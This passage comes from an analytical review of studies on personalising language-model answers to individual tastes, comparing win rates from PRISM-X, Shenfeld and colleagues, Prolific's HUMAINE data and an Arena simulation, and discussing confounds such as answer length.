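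The profile version scored 3.61 points below the untuned version, which had no personalisation. Much of this gap was due to length, because participants tended to choose longer answers. The profile version's opening answers averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the untuned version and 355 for the two trained ones. The researchers used small models and didn't optimise the descriptions, so profiles may work better in current commercial assistants.

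When the researchers controlled for answer length, the individual version still beat the untuned one, while the pooled version lost more of its advantage. This suggests that individual tuning captured something besides a general liking for longer answers. But the only individual version each participant tried was the one tuned to their own ratings. To show that the extra 1.46 points came from a match with personal taste, the researchers would also have to give people a version tuned to somebody else's ratings.

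The two-year gap makes this a demanding test, since people's tastes may have changed. When participants reread their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. But someone who still wants an assistant to be honest and concise can score particular answers quite differently than before.

Participants' judgments also varied within a single sitting. Kirk and colleagues ranked the four versions by each person's scores and compared that ranking with the one the same person gave directly. The top choice matched 68.8% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 68% in the three-day retest, because chance alone would produce a match 25% of the time with four versions, compared with 50% in the retest, and because participants judged the same conversations in two ways rather than judging them again later. Still, people's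 scores and rankings disagreed about their favourite almost a third of the time, so no system trained on one can fully predict the other.

A smaller experiment seems to show a much bigger benefit. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) represented each person's taste much as Barreto and colleagues did, as weights on a few shared features such as informality and brevity. Their 28 volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 choices, which the system used to estimate their weights, then 15 more between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version revised to suit them. Volunteers preferred the revised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57 to 77%).

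The comparison was with a generic model, so we can't tell how much of the 67% came from personal taste. If most of these volunteers liked livelier answers than GPT-4o's default, a livelier revision would have won without knowing anything about the individual. PRISM-X suggests this is a real concern, since most of its improvement over a generic model came from pooled ratings. Shenfeld and colleagues could have tested for this by giving each volunteer revisions chosen for the average volunteer. Each volunteer's 15 test choices also came right after the 15 used for learning, so the result could reflect a passing mood as well as a lasting taste.

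The method may still be a better way to learn tastes than collecting ordinary ratings. The system picked each new pair of answers to resolve what was most uncertain about the person's tastes. In tests on existing data, 15 choices between pairs picked this way achieved what took more than 40 choices between randomly selected pairs.

### Habits of judging

Prolific's HUMAINE study has far more people than PRISM but even less information about each one. By June 2026 it had 50,769 votes for a winner from 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, or about two votes each. Its predictions of the winner were right 66% of the time at best. Information about the rater barely improved them, which isn't surprising given how few votes most people cast. Sorting raters into hidden groups with different preferences didn't help either.

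Prolific suggests that 66% accuracy may be a natural ceiling, because one general impression accounts for 65% of the variance in participants' ratings. The similarity of the two numbers is probably a coincidence, since the first is a share of correct predictions and the second is a share of variance. A predictor that explained 65% of the variance in how much better one model seemed than the other would correctly predict the preferred model about 80% of the time.

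Prolific found that people have habits in how they judge. Participants name an overall winner and also compare the two models on four qualities, such as communication style and trust. In about 42% of votes, they rated the winner better on nearly everything. In 41%, they rated it better on some qualities and tied on the others, and in 17% they rated the loser better on at least one. Prolific divides these groups into finer patterns, and people repeated their own patterns 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. A person's past votes also helped predict whether they would pick a winner or declare a tie.

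These habits may partly come from how people fill in forms, since a hurried participant can favour the same model on every question. Even if the habits are genuine, a developer can't use them to predict which answer a person would like. Demographics didn't help either, because people of different ages, countries, education levels and ethnicities judged answers in almost the same ways.

### Why the estimates differ so much

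Fradkin and colleagues' Arena simulation suggests that knowing people's tastes is valuable, while the PRISM studies suggest that it adds little. The table compares the main results by how often people prefer one answer to the other. For PRISM-X, the table uses participants' favourites among the opening answers and leaves out the versions not being compared.

| Comparison | Win rate | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
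| Answer chosen for the request and the user's tastes, against the best single model (Arena) | 65% | Simulated users |
| Answer chosen for the request alone, against the best single model (Arena) | 54% | Simulated users |
| Answer revised to suit the person, against ordinary GPT-4o (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 67% | 28 volunteers |
| Individual version against untuned version (PRISM-X) | 59% | 530 PRISM participants |
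| Pooled version against untuned version (PRISM-X) | 56% | 530 PRISM participants |
| Individual version against pooled version (PRISM-X) | 53% | 530 PRISM participants |

The Arena simulation assumes that the system knows each user's tastes exactly, while the PRISM studies had to learn them from about six conversations per person. Chen and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation of how much this difference matters. The parts of their model common to all participants explain about 26% of the variation in scores for answers to the same request. Knowing everyone's lasting tastes for the five features that clearly divide people could explain about another 7%, assuming the features are unrelated, and would raise accuracy by a little over two percentage points. With tastes learned from five other conversations, the gain falls to about a tenth of a percentage point, which is close to what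 Chen and colleagues found.

Two points is still a small gain, partly because of PRISM's 50-word limit. Half of the answers in Chen and colleagues' sample had 57 words or fewer, while Arena answers average about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words. People's tastes may be no weaker in PRISM. In both collections, the spread between people in the weight they give to length is about three quarters of the average weight. But someone who dislikes long answers has less to object to when every answer is a short paragraph.

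Knowing a person's taste is also more useful for choosing an answer for them than for predicting which answer they will choose. If a user liked tables, the Arena simulation could search ten answers for one with a table. PRISM's predictors had to rank the answers people had seen, including many pairs that didn't differ in any way the person cared about.

PRISM also gives some idea of how much of the spread in the Arena votes reflects lasting taste, which the votes alone can't show. In PRISM, about half of the variance in how much weight participants gave to length came from differences between conversations by the same person. If the same is true on Arena, the simulation overstates how much an assistant could gain by learning who likes long answers, because it keeps each user's tastes fixed. Its estimates for formatting may be more accurate, since the weight PRISM's participants gave to lists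 and headings hardly changed between conversations.

AI models that play the part of users can be even more misleading. When Shenfeld and colleagues had AI models stand in for PRISM's participants, the models chose answers based on the participants' own written instructions over ordinary ones 62% of the time. Real participants who returned for PRISM-X liked the profile version less than the untuned one, though that study used different profiles and models. Kirk and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the conversations that person had just had, and asked it to rank the four versions as the participant would. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, while participants' own scores and rankings matched 68.8% of the time.
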